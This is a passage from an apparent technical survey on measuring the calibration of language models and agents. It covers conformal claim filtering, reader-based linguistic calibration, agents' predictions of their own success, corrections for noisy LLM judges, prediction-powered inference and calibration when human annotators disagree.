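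Later work sets standards for splitting text into claims. In *DecMetrics* (2025), the claims should cover the whole text, follow from it and not overlap. *TriQua* (2026) instructs the splitting model to keep only objective statements that a fact-checker could test, and not to split the user's question.

Even when claims are objective, easy ones can hide poor calibration on the rest. Suppose a model makes ten specific claims with a confidence of 0.80 and gets six right, so its ECE is 0.20. It then adds ten safe claims, such as "she competed in athletics", with a confidence of 1, and gets them all right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the ECE falls to 0.10, but the specific claims are as unreliable as before. An auditor should therefore report results for specific claims separately, and say how many claims each answer contains.

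### Why calibrated claims do not give a calibrated answer

Suppose a model writes biographies containing 20 claims each, gives every claim a confidence of 0.95, and gets 95% of all the claims right. Its confidences are calibrated, and the biographies average 19 correct claims. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in a biography are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But errors in one text often have a common cause. If the model confuses two people with the same name, it may get the birthplace, career and awards all wrong.

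| Pattern of errors | Average number correct | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one error in every biography | 19 | 0% |
| Independent errors | 19 | 36% |
| One biography in ten confuses two people, and each of its claims has a 50% chance of being wrong | 19 | 90% |
| One biography in twenty is wrong throughout | 19 | 95% |

The claim-level reliability diagram is the same in all four cases, so the auditor has to count how many whole answers are correct. She can also check for clustering by measuring the variance in the number of errors per biography. It would be 0.95 if errors were independent, but it is 9.5 in the third row.

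Clustering also makes the claim-level results less certain. With 100 biographies, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.5 percentage points if errors are independent and 2.2 points if each biography is entirely right or entirely wrong. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole biographies.

### Judging an answer by its reader's forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for a whole text by the forecasts a reader makes about related questions after reading it. For example, a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and then has to judge which condition the patient has. If the note says "I estimate that it is condition A with 60% confidence, though B or C are possible", the doctor might give A a probability of 0.6. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if the doctor's forecasts are calibrated, so that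 diagnoses given a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time.

This definition covers phrases such as "I am fairly sure" as well as numbers, because only the reader's forecast counts. The result therefore applies only to a particular reader and set of questions. For example, a cautious doctor and a trusting one may infer different probabilities from the same note.

Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, in two stages. In the first, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how many paragraphs contained it. They then fine-tuned the small model to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader answered a trivia question from the text, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. This is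 the log-loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards text that leads the reader to the true probabilities.

The comparison model had learned from the same data, but with a reward for factual correctness. On new trivia questions, human and simulated readers' forecasts had a much lower ECE and were at least as accurate when based on the linguistically calibrated model. For simulated readers, this also held on science and biomedical questions, which were not part of the training.

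The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text. Some of the improvement probably comes from including any hedges, since a reader who trusts a text without them will be nearly certain of every answer. But the reliability diagrams show points close to the diagonal across a wide range of confidences, which a model could not achieve by hedging everything equally.

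The researchers also had the model write biographies of 500 people, a task it had not trained on, and measured calibration over the pooled claims. Its ECE and accuracy were both better than those of models that stated no confidence. Even before reinforcement learning, its claims were more accurate than those of the model trained for factual correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims, so the gain in accuracy does not show that the model had more information about these people.

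### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Another approach is to delete doubtful claims until the whole answer is likely to be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapt conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses graded examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. To make at least 80% of answers free of errors, the auditor could proceed as follows:

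1. Collect 99 answers, split them into claims and give each claim a score. A higher score should mean that the claim is more likely to be true.
2. Grade every claim by hand.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If an answer has a true claim at 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a true one at 0.6, the threshold must be just above 0.7, and the true claim at 0.6 goes too.
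4. Sort the 99 thresholds and take the 80th smallest.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and merge the rest into a text.

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, that threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the 80th smallest of the 99 known thresholds, in which case every remaining claim is true. For n graded answers and a permitted error rate α, the rule is to use the threshold ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

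This argument doesn't require independent errors, because the method ranks whole answers. It doesn't require calibrated scores either. If the scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the method has to delete more true claims and may delete every claim.

The guarantee does rest on three assumptions:

- The graded and new questions are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source in no particular order.
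- The grades are right.
- Merging the remaining claims neither adds nor removes any.

It is also an average over all questions, so answers about famous people could be free of errors 95% of the time and answers about obscure people only 65%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that Cherian and colleagues extended the method to groups of prompts in 2024, using ideas from multicalibration.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets and graded every claim themselves. The best score was the number of times a claim appeared in five other answers to the same prompt. For biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of errors, and deleting about half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, about three quarters of the original answers were free of errors, and deleting a quarter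 of the claims raised this by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

In the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method deleted his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. The researchers counted subjective statements as correct, so the method could keep vague praise. With only 50 prompts per dataset, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits of the data.

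Deleting claims separately works less well for reasoning, where removing one step can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that the original method keeps a claim if the known facts imply it, regardless of which other claims it keeps, and develops a version for chains of reasoning.

Other successors examine what happens when new questions differ from the graded ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies models that look up documents before answering. It points out that changing how questions are worded, the language model or the splitting tool can break exchangeability.

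*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to flag scientific claims that the cited passage does not support. The threshold was set and tested on 1,375 supported and 1,375 unsupported claims, and it caught close to the target share of unsupported ones. But real citation errors are harder to catch, because the passage is usually on the right topic. The checking model gave much higher support scores to the unsupported claims in a second, human-labelled dataset, so a threshold set on easy errors would miss many of them. Setting a new threshold with errors like those expected in use restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more claims.

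### What counts as success for an agent

An agent's predicted chance of success is also meaningless until someone defines success. Suppose an agent asked to repair five files always repairs exactly four. Its chance of success is zero if only a complete repair counts, but its expected score is 0.8 if each file earns equal credit. A prediction of 80% is therefore 80 percentage points too high under the first rule and perfectly calibrated under the second.

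The auditor should therefore ask the agent about an exact event, such as "all five files pass their tests within 70 steps". Coding benchmarks usually count a task as a success only if the required tests pass. If partial results are useful, the auditor can ask for the expected share of the work completed and compare it with the actual share. She can also ask for each file's probability of passing, but multiplying these will not give the chance of a complete repair if one early mistake can spoil several files.

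An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents on customer service tasks and checked separately whether the agents had followed rules such as verifying the customer's identity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing confidence with the correctness of both the process and the final answer. For a refund, the auditor would ask for one probability that the agent gives the customer the right amount and another that it does so while following every rule.

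### Comparing predicted and actual success

Predicting an agent's chance of success before a run can help decide whether to start it. A prediction made during the run can help decide whether to stop it, and one made afterwards can help decide whether to accept the result. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions made at these three points on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems. For each of three models, one agent attempted the task and a second agent using the same model estimated the chance of success.

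Before the run, the second agent could read the program but not execute it. During the run, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of steps | 75% of steps | After | After, looking for bugs |
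|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +32 | +12 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +65 | +45 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +31 | −10 | +34 | +20 |

Confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% to 17%, while its AUC for distinguishing the two kinds of run fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The drop in confidence would therefore be a poor reason to stop a run.

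Estimates made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.64 compared with 0.51 to 0.58. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. The earlier estimates did better in all three models, but the differences are well within the uncertainty of a 100-task sample.

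Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. For GPT, it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally, so a simple correction of the scores would have worked at least as well. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for bad solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Using the model's actual success rate as the estimate for every task would have been more accurate than any of the estimates made before or after the run. This constant estimate would produce Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best scores in the study, including those from combined estimates, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

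Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had earlier found a different pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They gave ten models 499 programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. All the models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. Part of the difference in results may also arise because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of trouble.

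In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions were roughly sensible given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted jobs they could not do. Some, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after failures and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit.

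Newer models may be better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks. They asked each model for its confidence after it finished a task. Recent models, especially Claude models, were noticeably better calibrated. Their confidence also separated successes from failures better on the customer service tasks, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve without better self-assessment. For example, a model that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

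The 26 customer service tasks came from a set of 50 about airline bookings. The researchers excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Including those 24 made the agents look worse calibrated, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Smaller models still overestimate their success considerably. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and predicted their success before starting. On the easier of two benchmarks, the predictions were 13 points too high for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 38 points too high for Qwen3.5-9B, a small one. On the harder benchmark, they were 15 and 41 points too high. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

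### Training agents to predict their results

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises methods that judge an agent's confidence only from its last action and proposes using the whole record of the run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trains the agent to state, at every step, the probability that the run will succeed. The reward for each estimate is based on its Brier score against the run's final result.

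He trained a small Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Across all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Most of this improvement came from the model learning that success was rare. Only 20% of the runs succeeded, and only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were about four times as long. Assigning every step a probability of 0.057 would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so some were hardly better than this constant.

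An agent's confidence can also appear to predict success because it tracks how long a run has lasted. Across all steps, a rule that gave later steps lower scores separated successes from failures better than the untrained agent's confidence did, and at least as well as the trained agents' confidence. Hathidara therefore also examined the first three steps alone, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task.

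The training helped the agent recognise hard tasks early, raising the AUC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The agent did not become detectably better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second text game, TextWorld, it improved at this in the first few steps, but the improvement disappeared over the full run. An operator could use such an agent's early confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but there is little evidence yet that it can show when an attempt has started to go wrong.

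## Grading when the answer key is missing or unreliable

A calibration check compares confidence with grades, so errors in the grades become errors in the result. An auditor without a reliable answer key may face any of three situations:

- **Noisy grading.** A correct answer exists, but the grader makes mistakes. For example, a judge may accept the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. Calibration keeps its usual meaning, but the auditor has to work back from the grades to the truth.
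- **Costly grading.** Experts could settle every case, but the auditor can afford only a few hundred. Calibration again keeps its usual meaning, and the auditor estimates it from a sample.
- **Disagreement.** Competent people differ over whether a comment is abusive, and no single answer is correct. A confidence of 0.70 can then mean that 70% of people would choose that label.

If three of five doctors call a scan diseased, the other two may be mistaken, or the scan may be ambiguous. We may not be able to tell which from the grades alone. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) describes separating errors from genuine disagreement as an important challenge.

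### How a judge's errors distort calibration

Suppose a language model acts as the judge for a set of answers that all have a confidence of 0.80. It passes 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and 80% of the answers overall. The model under audit looks perfectly calibrated. But if θ is the true accuracy, then

0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ),

which gives θ = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. The model is overconfident by 7 percentage points.

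In general, if q is the share of answers that the judge passes, s the share of right answers it passes, and f the share of wrong answers it passes, then

θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and notes that most evaluations report the uncorrected figure without a confidence interval.

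*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the bias that amounts to the share of answers wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed. Here the bias is 10.9% minus 3.6%, or 7.3 points, and grading more answers with the same judge would not reduce it.

The bias also changes with accuracy, so it bends the whole reliability curve. With this judge, a perfectly calibrated model would appear underconfident at most levels:

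| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 |

The correction has its own uncertainty, because people have to grade some answers to measure s and f. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the approximate variance:

[ q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀ ] / (s − f)²,

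where M is the number of answers that the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers that people have checked. With 500 judged answers and 100 checked answers of each kind, the standard error is 5 points, nearly as large as the correction itself. A judge that barely separates right from wrong has a small s − f, which magnifies every error. More judging shrinks only the first term.

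The correction can fail completely if the judge's error rates vary with confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 400 are right, and 200 answers with a confidence of 0.50, of which 100 are right. The judge passes 95% of right answers at both levels. It passes 60% of the wrong answers at 0.95 but only 20% of those at 0.50, so its overall rate for wrong answers is 40%. An auditor who uses the overall rate gets these results:

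| Confidence | True accuracy | Passed by the judge | "Corrected" accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The model's answers at 0.95 are overconfident by 15 points but appear overconfident by only 8, while its answers at 0.50 are perfectly calibrated but appear overconfident by 18 points.

A judge that learned from text similar to the audited model's may share the misconception behind a confident mistake. Judges also do worse on cases that people find hard. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each reply. A judge giving yes-or-no grades scored 0.93 where all five agreed, 0.80 where a majority did, and 0.755 where one label had the most votes but not a majority. If a model's confidence also depends on difficulty, the judge's error rates will vary with that confidence.

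An auditor should measure the judge's error rates separately at each confidence level, which takes more human grades. The rates may also differ between the models being graded. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends measuring the judge's quality on each model before using one set of error rates for a comparison.

### When the grader and the confidence measure share a bias

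Grading errors can also change which confidence measure looks best. Researchers often rank these measures by AUC, which reflects how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, they pull every AUC towards 0.5 by the same factor. With the first judge above, AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 would become about 0.70 and 0.64, so the better measure would still rank first.

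In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that this protection disappears when the grader's errors correlate with the confidence measure. In their main example, both sequence probability and the scores from some automatic graders fall as answers get longer.

One such grader, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer, in the same order, with the share of the model's words that match the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words have no match. With the common pass mark of 0.5, the grader marks the longer answer wrong. The longer answer also has a lower sequence probability, so the confidence measure appears to predict a mistake that the model didn't make.

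Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders on question answering, with four datasets, four language models and eight confidence measures. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty did about as well as real confidence measures when the graders compared words or embeddings, but came last when language models did the grading.

To decide which graders to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. This version doesn't penalise length, but a model can exploit it by listing several different answers. Many of the other graders were sensitive to the pass mark, and the best mark varied between datasets.

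Santilli and colleagues suggest that a shared length bias may explain why an earlier benchmark ranked sequence probability so highly. They also list Farquhar and colleagues' study of semantic entropy among those that used a word-overlap grader, though that study also used a language-model judge.

Switching to a judge removes most of the length bias but not every shared bias. If the same language model supplies the confidence and grades the answers, one weakness can affect both. A judge might also respond to the writing style that accompanies high stated confidence. An auditor should use a different model as the judge and compare its grades with human grades before relying on it for a new task.

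### Estimating calibration from several unreliable graders

When several graders have labelled every case but none is reliable, a majority vote may not help much. If three independent graders each pass 40% of wrong answers, their majority vote still passes about 35%.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct each label before calculating the ECE. If a grader passes a share s of right answers and f of wrong ones, they replace its label A, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

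(A − f) / (s − f).

For the judge in the first example, a pass becomes 1.09 and a fail becomes −0.73. These values make no sense for a single answer, but their average over a bin with 80% passes is 0.73, the true accuracy. The auditor averages the corrected labels from all the graders and compares the result with the confidence in each bin.

This requires the graders' error rates, which the auditor can sometimes work out without any correct labels. Three graders can produce eight patterns of passes and fails, and the frequencies of these patterns give seven independent values. The seven unknowns are two error rates for each grader and the overall share of right answers. The frequencies determine these unknowns if the auditor assumes that the graders make their mistakes independently and that a grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Without the second assumption, swapping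 "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit equally well.

Two graders provide only three facts, which are not enough to determine five unknowns. Hanada and Futami therefore split the cases into a low-score and a high-score group. This gives six facts and six unknowns, because the graders' error rates stay the same in both groups and only the share of right answers differs. The method works only if that share differs clearly between the groups.

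Their guarantee bounds the error in the estimated ECE by the sum of three terms, one each for bin width, sample size and the error in the estimated rates. It assumes that true frequencies change smoothly with the score, and that each grader's error rate on right answers and its error rate on wrong answers don't vary with the score.

The researchers tested the method on four public datasets with artificial errors added to the labels. They used the labels to recalibrate existing classifiers, replacing the scores in each bin with an average label, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) against the original labels.

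| Dataset | ECE before | After using raw labels | After using corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Using the raw labels made calibration worse on three of the four datasets. The correction worked well here, but the artificial errors followed the method's assumptions. The correction also didn't help every type of recalibration. Temperature scaling with corrected labels raised the ECE on MEPS to 0.121.

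A harder test used photographs of animals and vehicles that three people had each labelled. Recalibrating with their raw labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 0.028 to 0.005, but increased the ECE measured against the dataset's reference labels. An auditor who had only the raw labels would have reported a large improvement. Recalibrating with corrected labels increased the ECE against the raw labels and reduced it against the reference labels, even though the assumptions behind the correction may not hold for these photographs.

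The method is riskier when the three graders are language models, because they may have learned the same misconceptions. If all three mark the same wrong answer as correct, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

Other kinds of incomplete labels allow similar corrections. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of patients with confirmed pneumonia but has no record of who is healthy. If 20% of all patients are ill, 30% of the confirmed patients score 0.80, and 8% of all patients score 0.80, then the illness rate at that score is 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.08, or 75%. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) extends this reasoning to calibration within many groups. The method can also work with two unlabelled samples if the auditor knows the share of ill patients in each and the shares differ. The number of cases it needs grows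 only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But a wrong figure for the share of ill patients would bias every result.

### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

When people can grade some of the answers, an auditor can combine their grades with a judge's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) introduced a general method for this. The judge grades every answer, and people grade a random sample. The auditor uses the sample to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's overall result.

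Suppose the judge in the first example grades 10,000 answers that each have a confidence of 0.80, and passes 80% of them. People grade a random 200 of these answers. On those 200, the judge's pass rate is 7 points higher than the people's, so the estimated accuracy across all 10,000 is 73%.

This correction doesn't need separate error rates for right and wrong answers. It is unbiased even if the judge is lenient on some topics and harsh on others, because a random sample includes those topics in the right proportions on average. An auditor measuring calibration can apply it separately at each confidence level.

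*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate with a weight λ on the judge's grades:

estimate = λ × (average judge grade on the other answers) + average of (human grade − λ × judge grade) on the sample.

The estimate uses only the human grades when λ = 0 and equals the simple correction described above when λ = 1. The best weight depends on how well the judge predicts the human grades.

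| Method, with 200 human grades | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | 3.1 points |
| Human and judge grades, λ = 1 | 2.7 points |
| Human and judge grades, λ = 0.68 | 2.5 points |

The best weight here is 0.68. Without the judge, people would have to grade about 320 answers to reach the same precision. The Rogan–Gladen formula would do worse than the human grades alone, with a standard error of at least 3.8 points, because it uses the 200 human grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to estimate accuracy directly.

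The savings depend on how well the judge predicts human ratings. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), language models explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Even with the best weight, a judge that explains 8.5% can reduce the standard error by only 4.3%, and the actual changes ranged from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. Recalibrating the judges almost eliminated their average bias, but a constant that used no judge's grades matched the overall share of acceptable ratings about as well. Removing a judge's average bias therefore doesn't show that its grades are informative.

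### Choosing which answers people review

Many organisations have people check only a model's low-confidence answers. This may catch mistakes efficiently, but it cannot measure calibration, because nobody learns how often the confident answers are wrong.

Choi and colleagues divide the answers into strata by confidence. They draw a random sample from each stratum, measure its accuracy, and weight each stratum's result by its size. Confidence only determines the strata, so the estimate of overall accuracy is unbiased even if the confidence is badly miscalibrated. The estimate is more precise than one from a simple random sample if accuracy differs between the strata.

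The researchers simulated such reviews with multiple-choice questions whose answers they knew. GPT-5.5's true accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, was 80.5%. With 200 graded answers, the typical error was 2.5 points when each stratum's share of the sample matched its share of the answers. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Taking the same number from every stratum raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because most answers had high confidence and the sample included too few of them.

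An audit of calibration has a different goal, since it needs a precise result at every confidence level. Suppose a system has produced 100,000 answers, 10% with a confidence of 0.60, 20% with 0.80 and 70% with 0.95. The auditor wants the accuracy at each level to within 5 points, with 95% confidence. If she expects accuracy p at some level, she needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

graded answers there. At 0.80, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. The table uses the confidence itself as the expected accuracy and compares this plan with a proportional sample of the same total size.

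| Confidence | Grades for a 5-point margin | Grades in a proportional sample | Margin in the proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 369 | 69 | 12 points |
| 0.80 | 246 | 138 | 7 points |
| 0.95 | 73 | 481 | 2 points |
| Total | 688 | 688 | |

The proportional sample estimates overall accuracy more precisely, with a margin of 2.2 points compared with 3.7. But its margin at 0.60 is 12 points, which is too wide to tell a calibrated level from a poorly calibrated one.

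These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough at 0.95, where only three or four of the 73 answers may be wrong. Choi and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no approximation. It guarantees a margin of 5 points at any accuracy but requires 738 grades per level.

Choi and colleagues then asked whether human grades are more useful for measuring a judge's errors than for grading a model directly. They had each of eight models judge the other seven without seeing the correct answers, and compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with direct human grading. On MMLU-Pro, using the judge reduced the number of human grades needed for an equally precise result in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions with images, it did so in none. These comparisons favour the judge, because they assume unlimited free judging and the best possible mix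 of right and wrong answers to check.

A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human grades. GPT-5.5 judged the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with 89% accuracy and reduced the number of human grades needed by about a third. When a model is usually right, a judge that passes nearly everything has high accuracy but reveals little about the model's mistakes.

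The comparison concerns one overall accuracy figure. A judge could help more with a calibration curve if its error rates were the same at every confidence level, because the same 200 human grades would then correct every point on the curve. In the earlier example, the standard error in each of five bins would be 5 percentage points, compared with 7 if the 200 human grades were divided among the bins and used without the judge. But an auditor can't assume that error rates are constant. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require that assumption, but Choi and colleagues didn't include it in this comparison.

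### Repairing scores and testing what remains

An audit often leads to an attempt to fix the scores, and the fix needs testing too. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, describe a procedure for a language model that faces a new kind of question, for which few grades exist. It uses separate questions for each of three stages:

1. **Repair.** Train a probe to predict whether answers are right, using graded answers to familiar questions. Run the probe on ungraded answers to the new questions, and fit a rising curve that converts the model's confidence to the probe's average prediction.
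2. **Adopt.** Compare the old and new scores on graded answers to the new questions. Keep the old scores unless the evidence for the new ones is strong.
3. **Audit.** Test whether the remaining errors follow some feature of the answers.

The repair can work even with an inaccurate probe, because errors in opposite directions cancel and only the probe's average error at each score affects the curve. But if the probe's predictions are 0.08 too high everywhere, the average squared error rises by 0.08², or 0.0064, however many answers the auditor collects.

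Under the adoption rule, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each graded question that the new score will have the lower squared error. The stake grows with each win and shrinks with each loss. If the new score is no better than the old one, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance of finishing with 20 or more is at most 1 in 20. An auditor testing one repair at the 5% level therefore adopts it only if the stake reaches 20. With several candidate repairs, the required stake rises in proportion to their number.

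Across six changes of subject, task or difficulty, the repair lowered the average squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a curve fitted to graded answers from the old questions. Using the probe's predictions directly did even better in all six, so the repair is mainly useful where a system cannot run the probe on every answer. In 47,400 replayed comparisons, betting led to adopting a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older test.

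A lower squared error didn't always improve decisions. In one experiment, a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a reviewer. The repair lowered a Qwen model's highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero.

The audit looks for distinct groups among answers with the same score, such as answers to questions that require converting minutes to hours. Dey and colleagues multiply the residuals of pairs of answers to different questions, giving more weight to pairs of similar answers. If errors cluster among similar answers, the weighted products are positive on average. The test leaves out pairs of answers to the same question, since these often share mistakes and would cause false alarms.

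The test raised false alarms 4.9% to 5.9% of the time in seven artificial cases with perfect calibration, close to the intended 5%. A version with learned features raised them 6.3% of the time in another case.

Failing to find miscalibration doesn't establish calibration, as Dey and colleagues point out. An audit can miss a real error for several reasons:

- **Too few grades.** If a model's accuracy at a confidence of 0.80 is really 0.75, a standard test with 100 answers will detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.
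- **Missing features.** A test that compares answers by topic will miss errors that depend on the length of the question.
- **Biased grades.** The judge in the first example made an overconfident model look perfectly calibrated, and a larger sample would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

Before claiming good calibration, an auditor should choose the largest gap between confidence and accuracy she can accept, then show that the data rule out anything larger. For a limit of 5 points at a confidence of 0.80, the 90% confidence interval for accuracy should lie entirely between 0.75 and 0.85. Even a perfectly calibrated model needs about 700 accurately graded answers to have a 90% chance of passing. The claim covers only the average at that confidence level, not each group of answers within it.

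### When competent people disagree

When people reasonably disagree, more careful grading cannot produce a single answer key. The usual solution is to treat the majority's label as correct, but this can make a model that predicts people's opinions perfectly look badly calibrated. Suppose 60% of people call each of 100 comments abusive, and a model gives "abusive" a probability of 0.60 every time. The majority label is always "abusive", so the model's accuracy is 100% and its confidence appears 40 percentage points too low.

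*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used ChaosNLI to demonstrate the problem. In this dataset, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper used pairs of sentences on which an earlier group of five people had disagreed. An ideal predictor that gave the exact share of votes for each label had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority labels. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, had a lower ECE of 0.14.

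They propose comparing a model's probabilities with the votes on each case, in three ways:

- **Entropy** shows whether the model is as undecided as people are.
- **Ranking** shows whether it puts the labels in the same order.
- **Total variation distance** measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences.

If people split 60/30/10 across three labels and the model gives 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the model ranks the labels correctly, but the total variation distance is (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20. Comparing entropy alone can mislead, because a model can predict the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts 80% "yes" votes when the real share is 20%.

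Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of cases with very large errors, but also the number with almost no error. A calibration report based on majority labels would not have shown most of the remaining error.

Matching the votes on every case is a stricter standard than calibration, because the model must output the posterior probability for each case, with a randomly chosen person's label as the outcome. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* uses the same outcome but requires only ordinary calibration. Across the cases where the model gives its chosen label a confidence of 0.70, a randomly chosen person should agree with that label 70% of the time. The ideal predictor passes this test, so an auditor who stops treating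 the majority as the truth can still use the ECE.

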